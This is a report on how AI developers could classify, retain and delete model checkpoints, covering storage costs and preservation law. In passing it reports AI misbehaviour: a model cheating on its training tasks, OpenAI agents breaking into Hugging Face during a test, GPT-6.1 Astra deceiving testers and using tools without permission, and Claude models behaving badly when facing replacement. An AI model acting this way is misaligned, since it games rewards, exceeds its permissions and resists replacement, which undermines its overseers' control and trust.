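**Rollback** checkpoints are by far the most numerous class. Agrawal, Nookala and colleagues (2024), in *Inshrinkerator*, a paper on compressing checkpoints, cite a Microsoft cluster where training jobs failed every 45 minutes on average, and the language model OPT, which needed more than 100 restarts in two months. They also report that developers who fix a bug or change a setting often resume from a stable checkpoint partway through the run, to avoid repeating the early training. Recovering from a crash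 usually requires only the latest save, but recovering from a bug that went unnoticed for a week requires one from before the bug appeared. Both kinds of rollback require full state.

An **evaluation** checkpoint doesn't need the optimizer state, but its precision matters. If a team tested the 16-bit weights, a 4-bit version may score a little differently and fail to reproduce the result. The version from before safety training usually belongs in this category too.

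**Research** is the class most likely to accumulate unneeded checkpoints, since almost any checkpoint could be interesting to someone. Requiring a stated question keeps the class smaller. Once the team has answered "Does the model learn arithmetic before step 50,000?", it can delete the checkpoints, whereas "future interpretability work" has no end point. Agrawal and colleagues note that training can generate hundreds of checkpoints, so a loose definition gets expensive, even leaving aside the risk of theft.

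Only the company's lawyers should be able to add a checkpoint to the **legal** class or remove one from it. Legal is also the only class where deleting the optimizer state to save space could cause trouble, since a court or regulator may want the unaltered file.

**Archival** checkpoints should be few. The National Archives finds that the vast majority of federal records don't deserve permanent preservation. Agencies recommend which records to keep permanently, but the National Archives decides. A developer could similarly have someone outside the training team approve each archival checkpoint, since people tend to overrate the historical importance of their own work. Each archived checkpoint also needs the model's architecture and the code that converts text into tokens, because the weights can't be used without them.

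Agrawal and colleagues also mention that companies keep checkpoints from live products for long periods for "debugging, reliability, and provenance". A schedule would need to split these up by purpose. The previous release, which a company keeps in case the new one has problems, is a rollback checkpoint, although only its weights are needed. A checkpoint kept to record where a product came from is closer to an archival one.

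### Choosing the class when the checkpoint is saved

The best time to assign a class is when the job writes the file, because someone still knows why the file exists. Six months later, a person cleaning up storage has only a file name and a date. The training program can record the run, step, parent and hash, so an engineer only has to supply the class and the owner. For automatic saves, the engineer can do that once, when launching the job.

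If the program can't save a checkpoint until the register accepts the entry, and the register is offline, the run may lose hours of work at the next crash. A safer default is to save the unclassified checkpoint anyway and mark it as rollback, which is normally the shortest-lived class. The system would also record whoever launched the job as the owner and warn that person before the checkpoint expires.

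At least one small research project has worked much like this. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026) converted a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, so that it passes its working state through the same middle layers several times. Shapiro funded the work himself and ran it on Google Colab. Training a model on a new skill often damaged skills it already had, so he needed to be sure that no later experiment started from a damaged checkpoint.

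Shapiro therefore marked exploratory runs that retrained the full block of middle layers "disposable_measurement" from the start. Later training could not start from these runs, and every checkpoint that didn't qualify for promotion had to be deleted once the measurement was complete. Each promoted checkpoint got a SHA-256 record. Any run that continued from an earlier one had to identify its exact source checkpoint and that checkpoint's test results before loading the model. These records supply the register's hash and parent fields, and the "disposable_measurement" mark is something like its class field, assigned to the whole run.

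For example, in one disposable run, Shapiro wanted to test whether a skill the model had learned on its first two passes through the middle layers would carry over to the third and fourth. The model passed the preliminary check, with 46 of 64 and 64 of 64 correct on the first two passes. Before he could measure the later passes, its score on an older skill fell to 0.81, below his preset minimum of 0.93. The program deleted both checkpoints, leaving the question unanswered. Shapiro says the policy worked because no later run continued from a possibly damaged branch.

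It is a single case, and his aim was clean science, not protection from theft. Retraining a deleted branch of his half-billion-parameter model would also cost very little, whereas applying the same rule at a frontier developer might waste weeks of computing. A short delay between the measurement and the deletion would give the owner time to ask for a change of class, and would probably be worth the extra exposure to theft.

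Shapiro deleted checkpoints but kept the test results and row-by-row predictions in a public repository, which also links each claim in the paper to its evidence. A company can do the same and still know how a deleted checkpoint scored. But Shapiro didn't consistently record how long each computing session ran, so nobody can now reconstruct the total GPU hours, and the paper doesn't give a figure. A register that a company tried to complete afterwards would have similar gaps.

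### Checkpoints with two purposes and changes of class

The final pre-training checkpoint probably belongs to two classes. Engineers want it for rollback in case the next stage of training goes wrong, and evaluators want to test it. ISO's rule that the longest retention period applies would require keeping the full save for as long as the evaluators needed it, even though they have no use for most of the file.

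When the two purposes need different contents, the developer can keep a separate checkpoint for each. For the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier, it would copy the 140 GB of 16-bit weights into an evaluation checkpoint with its own entry in the schedule, and retain that copy after the 980 GB full save expires as a rollback checkpoint.

When two purposes need the same weights, it is better to keep one copy, in the class with the longer retention period, and list both owners. If the team with the longer claim finishes early, the expiry can be moved up to the other team's date.

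Copies of one checkpoint can also have different lifetimes, as the official and reference copies of an invoice do. The National Archives decides whether a copy is a record based on how staff use it, so several copies of one form may each be a record if each serves a separate purpose. The register's locations field should therefore show which copy is official and when each of the others expires.

A checkpoint's purpose can also change after it is saved. In a National Archives example, an agency that simply retains logs of its employees' AI use hasn't created federal records. If its security department then captures one employee's log for an investigation, that log becomes a record and goes into the case file. Similarly, if a model starts cheating on its training tasks and engineers trace the behaviour back to around step 80,000, the automatic rollback saves on either side of that step become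 the best evidence of how the problem began. They then belong in the evaluation category, even if they were a day from deletion.

When a checkpoint changes class, the register should record the old class, the new class, the date, the reason and who approved the change. The checkpoint itself should also change where possible. For example, one that moves from rollback to evaluation no longer needs its optimizer values, so they can be deleted. If each class has its own credentials, the checkpoint should also move to the store for its new class. A team could keep a checkpoint indefinitely by moving it from rollback to research to evaluation as each retention period ran out. To guard against this, whoever approves a change should see the earlier ones.

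### Fine-tuned and compressed versions

Further training produces a checkpoint with new weights, so a fine-tuned model needs its own entry, which lists the original as its parent. The fine-tuned model is classified by its own purpose. The parent field matters most at deletion. If a developer destroys a model because it is too dangerous to keep, all its fine-tuned descendants may still have the dangerous ability, and the developer needs the parent field to identify them.

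Some fine-tuning produces only a small add-on, called an adapter. In one version of his experiment, Shapiro froze the original weights and trained an adapter of about 6 million parameters, roughly 1% the size of the whole model. He confirmed with a hash that the base weights hadn't changed. An adapter like this does almost nothing without its base model, so a thief who took only the adapter would gain little, and a developer that deleted the base would in effect disable every adapter built on it. The company therefore has to keep the base for as long as it needs any of those adapters, which the parent field identifies.

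A quantised checkpoint holds the same model as the original but stores each weight in fewer bits, so the file is smaller and easier to steal. It makes sense to treat it as another copy of the original, with its own hash and the same expiry date, unless someone has given it a separate purpose. Otherwise a company could delete a model on schedule and still have a 4-bit version on a test server.

Agrawal and colleagues' system made checkpoints 26 to 39 times smaller during training, with negligible loss of accuracy in the trained models after as many as ten restarts. They tested it on models such as ResNet152, an image classifier, and GPT-2 Medium. Both are tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not carry over to frontier models.

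Part of the saving comes from delta encoding, which stores only the changes between one checkpoint and the next, so later files depend on earlier ones. Suppose a run saves a complete checkpoint at step 1,000 and only the changes at steps 2,000 and 3,000, and the team wants to keep step 3,000 for evaluation. If the rollback saves at steps 1,000 and 2,000 expire and a script deletes them, nobody can rebuild step 3,000. If the script keeps them to protect step 3,000, the company still has two checkpoints that it has recorded as expired. To avoid both problems, the deletion script has to write step 3,000 as a complete file before deleting the other two.

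### Working copies during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, produces copies of the weights faster than any other stage. Some machines update the weights while others, called inference workers, run the current version to generate attempts, so every inference worker needs the new weights soon after each update.

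*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, in which a 32-billion-parameter model was trained with inference workers contributed by volunteers around the world. The trusted training machines held the full state, split across their GPUs, and sent new weights to relay servers, which passed them to the workers in pieces. Each worker reassembled the checkpoint and compared its SHA-256 hash with one from the training machines. If the hashes didn't match, the worker discarded the file and moved on to the next version, because a second download would probably have been out of date before it finished.

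Jaghouar and colleagues kept only the last five versions on the relays to avoid filling the disks. This did little harm, because the trainers usually rejected attempts that came from outdated weights anyway. At the 16-bit precision the workers used, each version would take about 64 GB, so five would take about 320 GB on each relay.

The team published the model, so secrecy wasn't a concern. A frontier developer would keep such copies inside its own data centres, but the copying works the same way there and produces too many short-lived files to enter one by one. The register could instead have a single entry for each pool of machines, giving the run, the number of versions the pool may hold and the date the pool closes. Each version exists almost entirely to help produce the next one, so these checkpoints, unlike most, fit the federal idea of an intermediary record.

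A limit on the number of versions no longer removes old ones once training stops, because no new versions arrive to replace them. The last five, which are also the most capable the run produced, then stay on the relays until someone remembers to delete them. The pool's entry therefore needs a second rule that clears every machine when the run ends or stalls for more than a few days. The rule has to cover the inference workers as well as the relays, because each worker assembles its own complete copy.

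If the team wants to keep one of the versions, the training machines should save it separately under its own class. The team shouldn't copy it from a worker later, because by then it may be unclear which version that worker was running.

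## Setting the retention period for each class

Nobody has published retention periods for model checkpoints, but two US states have set periods for documentation about AI systems, and those are a reasonable starting point.

### Retention periods in New Jersey and Ohio

The more detailed example is the New Jersey Division of Revenue and Enterprise Services' *Guidelines for Developing Retention and Disposition Policies for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Systems* (2025), written for state and local agencies. The division considers any such policy provisional because uses of AI are changing quickly. It suggests agencies rate each AI system by how much its output could affect people. A tool that helps staff find the right form is rated low, a public chatbot about routine services moderate, and a system that decides applications for medical benefits high.

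An agency can then write one policy for every record connected with the system, or schedule the records series by series, a series being one kind of record. The top row of this table gives the division's example of a single policy, and the remaining rows are a selection from its series-by-series example. (The division's own table heads the seven-year column "Low", evidently a slip for "High".)

| Records | Low | Moderate | High |
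|---|---|---|---|
| All records under a single policy | Until business use ends | 1 year after shutdown or replacement | 7 years after shutdown or replacement |
| Source data | Until business use ends | 1 year after shutdown or replacement | 7 years after shutdown or replacement |
| Risk assessments | Until updated | 3 years | 7 years |
| Copies of budget records | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Contract terms | 7 years after the contract ends | 7 years after the contract ends | 7 years after the contract ends |
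| Responses to incidents | 7 years after shutdown or replacement | 7 years after shutdown or replacement | 7 years after shutdown or replacement |
| Records of disposition actions | Permanent | Permanent | Permanent |

The division considers a single policy the easiest to issue and run, but warns that it may lead agencies to keep some records too long and dispose of others too soon. The table shows both problems. A single policy would let an agency destroy the contract for a low-rated system as soon as it stopped using the system, although the contract's own line would keep it for another seven years. For a high-rated system, the agency would have to keep copies of budget records until seven years after shutdown, instead of for three years in total. Scheduling series by series gives an agency the most control, but the division thinks it may be cumbersome to maintain.

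None of the listed series covers model weights. The closest are technical specifications (which include design documents and test results), source data, and files that record changes to language models. The omission makes sense because the division expects most agencies to license language models from vendors, and those agencies would normally never hold the weights.

A single retention period for a whole training run would either keep thousands of automatic saves for as long as the one checkpoint that a safety team tested, or delete the tested checkpoint along with the automatic saves. A schedule with five classes takes little work to run, since software can apply most of it.

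New Jersey's retention periods grow longer as the stakes rise, so that an agency can account for decisions that seriously affected people. For model weights, high stakes are also a reason for shorter periods, because a more dangerous model does more harm if someone steals it. A developer can satisfy both concerns by keeping a dangerous model's test results, incident reports and register entries for many years and destroying its weights much earlier.

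The State of Ohio's *AI Strategy and Governance Repository* (2026) is a single entry covering strategy documents, inventories, research, correspondence and similar governance papers. It doesn't cover model weights. Five officials, including the state auditor and the state archivist, approved it in April 2026. Staff keep the records for five years and then delete them. For approved uses of generative AI, the five years run from the date of creation. The entry gives no starting point for the other records, so two careful people could arrive at different deletion dates.

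### Periods set by age, count or event

A retention rule can depend on a file's age, the number of newer files, or an event. "Destroy 30 days after saving" is an age rule, "keep the latest six" is a count rule, and "destroy when the run finishes" is an event rule.

Age rules are the easiest to enforce. A script needs only the save date, and an auditor can list every overdue file without asking anyone what it was for. This helps with research checkpoints, because their owners can nearly always think of a reason to keep them. But files keep aging while training is paused, so a run that stops for a month can lose every checkpoint it would need to resume.

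A count rule keeps storage steady throughout a run because it holds a fixed number of saves. If training stops, the existing saves stay in place because no new ones replace them. But the period they cover depends on how often the run saves. Six saves half an hour apart reach back about two and a half hours. If engineers shorten the interval to ten minutes because the hardware keeps failing, the same six reach back only 50 minutes, and a fault that goes unnoticed for an hour will be in all of them. A count rule also leaves the last six saves in storage after the run ends, as on the reinforcement-learning relays.

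An event rule fits the reason for keeping a file better than the other two. But someone usually has to record the event. If they forget, or the event never happens, a file due to be kept "until the project ends" may be kept forever.

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by combining the rules. The federal schedule for invoices, for example, counts six years (age) from final payment (event). For rollback checkpoints, a count can limit the number of saves while the run is open, an event can close the run, and a short period afterward can give people time to object. For classes that wait on an event, the developer should ask the owner whether a checkpoint is still needed once it reaches a maximum age, but shouldn't delete it automatically, because an owner who doesn't reply may be on holiday.

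### Paused runs and shelved models

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 show that an age rule can suit rollback checkpoints poorly. That summer, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy while it tightened security. In August, OpenAI wrote that its largest planned frontier run "remains on hold". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing.

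OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes preparations for releasing GPT-6 Astra, reports that the hold on the larger runs lasted longer than the two-week pause. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

If the company's rule had been to destroy rollback checkpoints 14 days after saving them, the run's own saves would all have expired by 28 August. It is hard to tell how much work would have been lost, because OpenAI called the run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it. If the run was already under way, engineers would have had to repeat it from the start. If it had not yet begun, the checkpoint it was going to start from would have been at risk, and that checkpoint could represent months of pre-training.

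A longer age limit would only postpone the problem. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Later that month, it paused training of its most capable models, and a spokesman said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place" (Wheatley, 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*). When the pause began, nobody could have known how many days it would last. If rollback checkpoints are kept until the run finishes or the company cancels it, nobody has to guess.

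A pause in training weakens the case for keeping every rollback save, because machines that aren't training can't crash partway through a step. The owner could keep only the newest save that loads correctly and one from a day or so earlier, and move both to a better-guarded store. If the pause follows misbehaviour by the model, as OpenAI's did, the owner should move any saves investigators need into the evaluation class before deleting the others.

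GPT-6.1 Astra shows how event triggers can also go wrong. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, drawing on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, describes internal tests in which the model was more deceptive than its predecessors and used outside tools without permission. OpenAI canceled the release but will still use the same base model for future generations of GPT-6, though Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* says only that the company hopes to do so.

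A rule that kept checkpoints "until release" would keep GPT-6.1 Astra's checkpoints indefinitely, because the model won't be released. The federal invoice schedule avoids this problem by using "final payment or cancellation" as its trigger, and a checkpoint schedule also needs to cover cancellation.

After cancellation, the base model would stay in the rollback class because it remains a starting point for later training. Its new trigger would be the end of the last run that depends on it. It is unclear from the reports about the base model whether OpenAI is also keeping the checkpoint of GPT-6.1 Astra itself, but the company plans to investigate the root cause of the model's behaviour, which would be difficult without that checkpoint. Under the five classes, it would become an evaluation checkpoint and expire some time after the investigation closes.

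### The training data behind a rollback checkpoint

A rollback checkpoint has to record the run's position in its training data. Otherwise the restarted run may repeat or skip some examples.

*BatchWeave* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a data-storage system that lets training resume from the right batch after a rollback. The system keeps numbered versions of a list of all the batches prepared so far, in the order the model will use them. After each checkpoint, the training software saves the list's version number and the step reached within it alongside the weights. After a rollback, every machine reads those two numbers and continues from the matching batch.

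The batches must also be available, and they can be very large. In one of the team's examples, a recording of a robot folding cloth takes up 2.5 to 365 MiB, depending on video compression, and 22.2 GiB once the software has prepared it for training. Developers can't keep all of that data for the length of a run. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data during the run, so developers can't count on recreating a deleted batch from the original files.

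General-purpose streaming systems delete data when it reaches a certain age or when storage fills up, without regard to which checkpoints still need it. Some delete a batch once the training machines have received it. That isn't safe either, because the machines may crash before they save what they learned from it. In BatchWeave, each training process *i* records the list version *W* that it was using at its latest checkpoint, and the system takes the smallest:

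$$W_{\text{global}} = \min(W_1, W_2, \ldots, W_N)$$

It may delete only lists older than this, along with the batches that no later list needs.

BatchWeave uses an event rule for data, and the retention periods for data and checkpoints have to match. A developer that keeps daily rollback saves for two weeks also has to keep two weeks of prepared batches, back to the oldest save. If the data team deletes batches after seven days, engineers can still load the older saves but can't repeat the training that followed. Sun and colleagues tested BatchWeave on only 64 GPUs, so its speed at frontier scale is unproven, but developers need to keep matching data at any scale.

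### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is an illustration. No standard, law or company sets these periods for checkpoints, and a developer would need to replace them with its own after an appraisal.

| Class | Trigger | Period | Reasons to lengthen it | Reasons to shorten it | Final action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The owner records that the run has finished or the company has cancelled it | Latest six saves and latest 14 daily saves until the trigger; then 30 days | The next training stage hasn't passed its checks; engineers suspect an old fault | The run pauses and needs fewer saves | Destroy, after copying out any weights that another class needs |
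| Evaluation | The developer retires the model or decides not to release it | 1 year | An open investigation; a disputed result | The checkpoint lacks safety training and its tests are complete | Destroy the weights; keep the results |
| Research | The team answers its stated question | 90 days, and at most 1 year after saving unless renewed | Reviewers ask for another experiment | Nobody has loaded the checkpoint for six months | Destroy |
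| Legal | The company's lawyers release it in writing | Set by the law, contract or hold | A new claim or request | None without the lawyers' agreement | Return to its former class, or destroy if that period has ended |
| Archival | An approver outside the training team accepts it | No end date; review every 5 years | A public promise to preserve the model | A review finds it too dangerous to keep, or no software can run it | Keep, or destroy after a review |

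The **rollback** row sets a number of daily saves to keep instead of a 14-day age limit. Both rules keep the same saves while training runs normally, but a count also prevents saves from being deleted during a pause. The software should delete the oldest save only after it has written a new one and confirmed its hash, for much the same reason that BatchWeave doesn't delete data merely because it has been delivered. The 30 days at the end give engineers time to start the next stage of training and find out whether anything is wrong with what they inherited.

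A product's previous release is also a rollback checkpoint, but its retention period should start when its successor is released, not when a training run ends. The old release becomes unnecessary once the successor has served customers long enough that nobody expects to switch back, perhaps 60 days.

For **evaluation** checkpoints, retirement is a convenient trigger because developers announce it in advance. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to its *Model deprecations* page. It announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 June 2026 and retired the model on 5 August. Under the one-year rule, an evaluation checkpoint of a model retired that day would expire on 5 August 2027. New Jersey sets the same one-year period for systems of moderate impact.

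When a retention period begins at retirement, it should run from the model's last retirement date on any platform. Amazon's Bedrock service and one of Google's set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so customers there can still be using a model after Anthropic has retired it on its own platform. If something went wrong for one of those customers, the developer would want to be able to test the model again.

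Versions from before safety training are the hardest evaluation checkpoints to schedule. They are among the most attractive to a thief, which is a reason to destroy them once their tests are complete. But testing improves, and a developer may want to check in a year whether an old model had a dangerous skill that the first tests missed. A workable compromise is to let these versions expire early by default and require a named person to request each extension, giving a new date and explaining what a later test would change.

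**Research** checkpoints get two limits because their trigger is the least reliable. Teams rarely announce that they have answered a question, and researchers drop some questions when they change projects. The one-year maximum covers these cases. The six-month test is easy to automate if the storage system logs who opens each file. The **legal** row has no number because the developer doesn't choose the period.

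In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons are that some users value particular models, that researchers can still learn from old ones, that some Claude models behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and, more speculatively, that the models might have interests of their own. Anthropic calls the promise a small, low-cost step that keeps open the option of making old models available again. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the company's full retirement process. As an entry in a retention schedule, the promise sets a minimum period but no final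 action, and it doesn't specify what happens to the weights if the company closes. It also covers only weights, so Anthropic remains free to delete optimizer values and the saves from the middle of a run.

Under promises of this kind, the storage location matters more than the number of copies. At the illustrative 2% yearly risk, a single copy has a 33% chance of being stolen over 20 years. At 0.1%, which might be achievable for an offline copy that almost nobody can reach, the chance is about 2%. Theft would usually matter less as the model aged, though a dangerous skill could stay valuable for longer. Because an **archival** checkpoint has no daily users, a developer can make access to it slow and inconvenient.

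Archival checkpoints can also become useless without anyone deleting them, because weights need software that can load them and hardware that can run them. New Jersey's division notes that any retention period assumes the underlying system stays in operation or the agency has a plan to move the records to a new one. At each five-year review, someone should load the archived model and rerun a few of its original tests.

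### A 90-day run worked through

A 1-trillion-parameter model training for 90 days without interruption and writing a full-state checkpoint every 30 minutes would produce 48 checkpoints a day, or 4,320 in all. At 14 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint is 14 TB, so the full set would take up about 60.5 petabytes (PB).

Now suppose the developer follows the rollback row and also keeps a weights-only copy every week for research and evaluation. These copies take 2 bytes per parameter, or 2 TB each. Ninety days contain 12 full weeks, so there are 12 weekly copies and one of the final model. Near the end of the run, the developer holds:

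| Kept | Number | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest saves, full state | 6 | 14 TB | 84 TB |
| Daily saves, full state | 14 | 14 TB | 196 TB |
| Weekly and final copies, weights only | 13 | 2 TB | 26 TB |
| All | 33 | | 306 TB |

That is about 0.5% of what the run wrote. The true peak is slightly higher for a few minutes at a time, because the software writes each new 14 TB save before it removes the oldest. For a model with *P* trillion parameters, *a* recent saves, *d* daily saves and *w* weights-only copies, the total in terabytes is

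$$S = P\,[14(a + d) + 2w]$$

A longer run increases this total only by adding weekly copies, and the interval between saves doesn't affect it at all. Saving every 15 minutes would double the storage needed to keep everything, to about 121 PB, but leave the selective total at 306 TB. However, the latest six saves would then cover half as much time.

Storage prices vary with the provider, the volume stored and how quickly the files must be available. The costs below assume $20 per terabyte per month, a round number chosen for illustration. They scale in proportion to the price, so a developer that pays half as much can halve them.

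| | Keep every save | Keep selected saves |
|---|---|---|
| Storage at the end of the run | 60.5 PB | 306 TB |
| Cost during the 90 days | About $1.8 million | Under $18,400 |
| Cost per month at the end | About $1.2 million | About $6,100 |
| Cost of the following year if nothing expires | About $14.5 million | About $73,000 |

The $1.8 million is less than three months at the full rate because saves accumulate during the run, and the average amount stored is about half the final amount. It is a little over 2% of the $78 million RAND cites as an estimate of GPT-4's training cost, so a well-funded developer could decide that deleting saves during a run isn't worth the effort.

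If a developer kept everything from the run under one policy and chose New Jersey's longest period, seven years after shutdown, storing it for those seven years would cost about $102 million, not counting the time the model was in use. That is more than the estimate for training GPT-4. Under the illustrative schedule, the developer would delete the 20 full-state saves 30 days after the run closes. The remaining 26 TB would cost $520 a month until those copies expire.

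Under the selective plan, engineers who discover on day 40 that something went wrong on day 20 would have no full-state save from before the fault, because the oldest is from about day 26. They could go back to the weights-only copy from day 14, but the restart would be rough without the optimizer's averages. A developer could close this gap by keeping the 13 weekly and final copies as full-state checkpoints. That would bring the total to 462 TB, still less than 1% of the full amount, and add about $3,100 a month at the end of the run. Exact replay would also require the training data from those weeks, which for video could take up far more space than the checkpoints.

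Cutting storage by 99.5% doesn't cut the risk of theft by as much, because a thief who gets into a shared store would still find the newest checkpoint among the 33 that remain. The smaller total does make it easier to store the classes separately. The developer could keep the 280 TB of rollback saves on storage that only the training system can reach, and the 26 TB of weights-only copies in another store for researchers and evaluators. A researcher's stolen password would then open the weights-only copies, including the final model, but not the optimizer values needed to continue the run smoothly. To protect the final weights as well, the developer could store them apart from the 12 weekly copies.

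## Legal duties to keep checkpoints and orders to delete them

A lawsuit or an official investigation can override any period in a retention schedule. Once a company has reason to expect one, it must stop deleting anything that might matter to the case, including files due for deletion. Regulators and courts can also order a company to destroy a model it wants to keep. Most of the law on preservation and deletion developed around documents and data, so applying it to model weights involves some guesswork.

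### When the duty to keep evidence begins

Many US courts hold that anyone who can reasonably foresee litigation must preserve relevant information, so the duty can begin well before anyone sues. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a federal court may do when a party loses electronic information it should have kept. In notes reproduced in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*, the committee that rewrote the rule in 2015 tells judges to consider how far the party was on notice that a suit was likely and that the information would be relevant, without being misled by hindsight.

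The rule covers electronic information of any kind, which presumably includes weights. A judge works through it roughly as follows.

1. Should the party have kept the information? If it disappeared before the duty arose, the rule doesn't apply.
2. Did the party fail to take reasonable steps to keep it? The rule doesn't demand perfection.
3. Can anyone restore or replace it? If so, the court takes no further measures.
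4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If so, the court may do what is needed to cure the harm, such as excluding some of the party's evidence or letting the jury hear about the loss.
5. Did the party mean to deprive the other side of the information? Only then may the court presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the whole case against the party. Even gross negligence isn't enough.

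Under the third question, surplus copies are fairly safe to delete. Deleting one of five identical copies loses nothing, as long as the hashes in the register show that the others match. Deleting every copy of an intermediate checkpoint is more serious, because engineers would have to retrain from an earlier save, if one survives. That would be expensive, and the weights probably wouldn't be identical.

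The committee also says a party may keep information in a cheaper form if that form is "substantially as effective", which matters a lot when the information takes up petabytes.

### Why routine deletion is easier to defend

Until 2015, the rule generally protected a party that lost information through the routine, good-faith operation of its computer systems. Routine operation is now only one factor in deciding whether the party took reasonable steps to preserve the information, and the committee notes that the prospect of litigation may require the party to interrupt it. A company that leaves its deletion script running after the duty to preserve has begun can't excuse the loss just because the deletion was automatic.

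A schedule still helps, mainly with files that disappeared before anyone expected a lawsuit. In *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI*, the lawyers Ramsden and Loring (2026) see a problem when a company can't explain whether it left information out on purpose, deleted it under an established schedule, or lost it despite a duty to keep it, but they don't regard missing information as a failure in itself.

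OpenAI trained on two datasets, Books1 and Books2, that came from Library Genesis (LibGen), a collection of pirated books. It deleted them in 2022, about a year before anyone sued it for copyright infringement, according to Legal Reader. OpenAI says these are the only training datasets it has ever deleted. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) reports that the company first gave "non-use" as the reason. When authors suing the company asked for details, it claimed that attorney-client privilege protected the reason.

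In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion. She thought they could help prove wilful infringement, which carries higher damages (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit*, 2025). OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to overturn the order. At a hearing in January 2026, he said privilege might protect the messages after all, but that the company's shifting position was "not a good look" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge*).

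OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for the deletion. But the people explaining a one-off deletion have to rely on memory and old messages, and they often have something at stake. If a dated schedule had required staff to destroy any dataset that nobody had opened for a year, OpenAI could have pointed to it, though the authors could still have asked who wrote the schedule and why.

A retention schedule can also hurt a company that doesn't follow it. The committee notes say that breaking another retention duty, including one in the company's own rules, doesn't prove that the company acted unreasonably in a particular lawsuit. But *Rule 37(e)*, an article in the Duke University journal *Judicature*, warns that a court may infer intent if a party disregarded a separate duty that it knew about and usually honoured. A developer that normally keeps evaluation checkpoints for a year, but deletes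 one after two months just as a complaint arrives, would have trouble explaining the deletion.

### The 2025 preservation order against OpenAI

The best-known preservation order against an AI developer came in the copyright case that the *New York Times* and other newspapers brought against OpenAI. It covered output logs, the stored records of what ChatGPT wrote to its users, but did not mention weights, checkpoints or training data.

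In January 2025, Judge Wang refused the newspapers' request that OpenAI preserve all the logs, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May, Wang directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The order applied even where a user or a privacy law required deletion. Three days later, Wang denied OpenAI's request to reconsider, and Judge Stein upheld the order on 26 June, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* reported.

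The order interrupted OpenAI's normal schedule of removing deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, according to the company's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI put the held chats in a separate secure system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. A developer under a legal hold could store checkpoints the same way, since a held checkpoint carries the same risk of theft as any other.

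OpenAI's duty to set aside new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required the company to keep the logs it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to websites that the newspapers had identified. Both sides' duties under Rule 37(e) continued, so OpenAI couldn't treat the end of the order as permission to delete anything relevant.

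*New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) advises companies to build systems that can pause deletion for one group of users, region or product at a time. It also suggests tracking how much data a hold preserves and what it costs, because courts narrow a hold when a company presents these figures. For checkpoints, the equivalent is a deletion script that can pause deletion for one training run or one class of checkpoints without affecting the others.

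The dispute over the logs continued after the order ended. In July 2026, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence. OpenAI called these "blatantly false allegations" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). The newspapers say it destroyed millions of chat histories, among other things, and want monetary sanctions and special jury instructions (Crane-Newman, *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI*). The sanctions could also stop OpenAI from relying on a sample of 20 million chats. In its August reply, OpenAI denied violating a preservation order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026).

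### Florida's lawsuit and the letter from 15 states

No known court order has required an AI developer to preserve weights, though Florida's case against OpenAI seemed a plausible place to find one. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a Florida court on 1 June 2026. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Florida's rules on lost evidence should therefore apply, rather than federal Rule 37(e).

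On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists six requests, none of which concerns keeping model weights. They include a ban on developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, and a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida.

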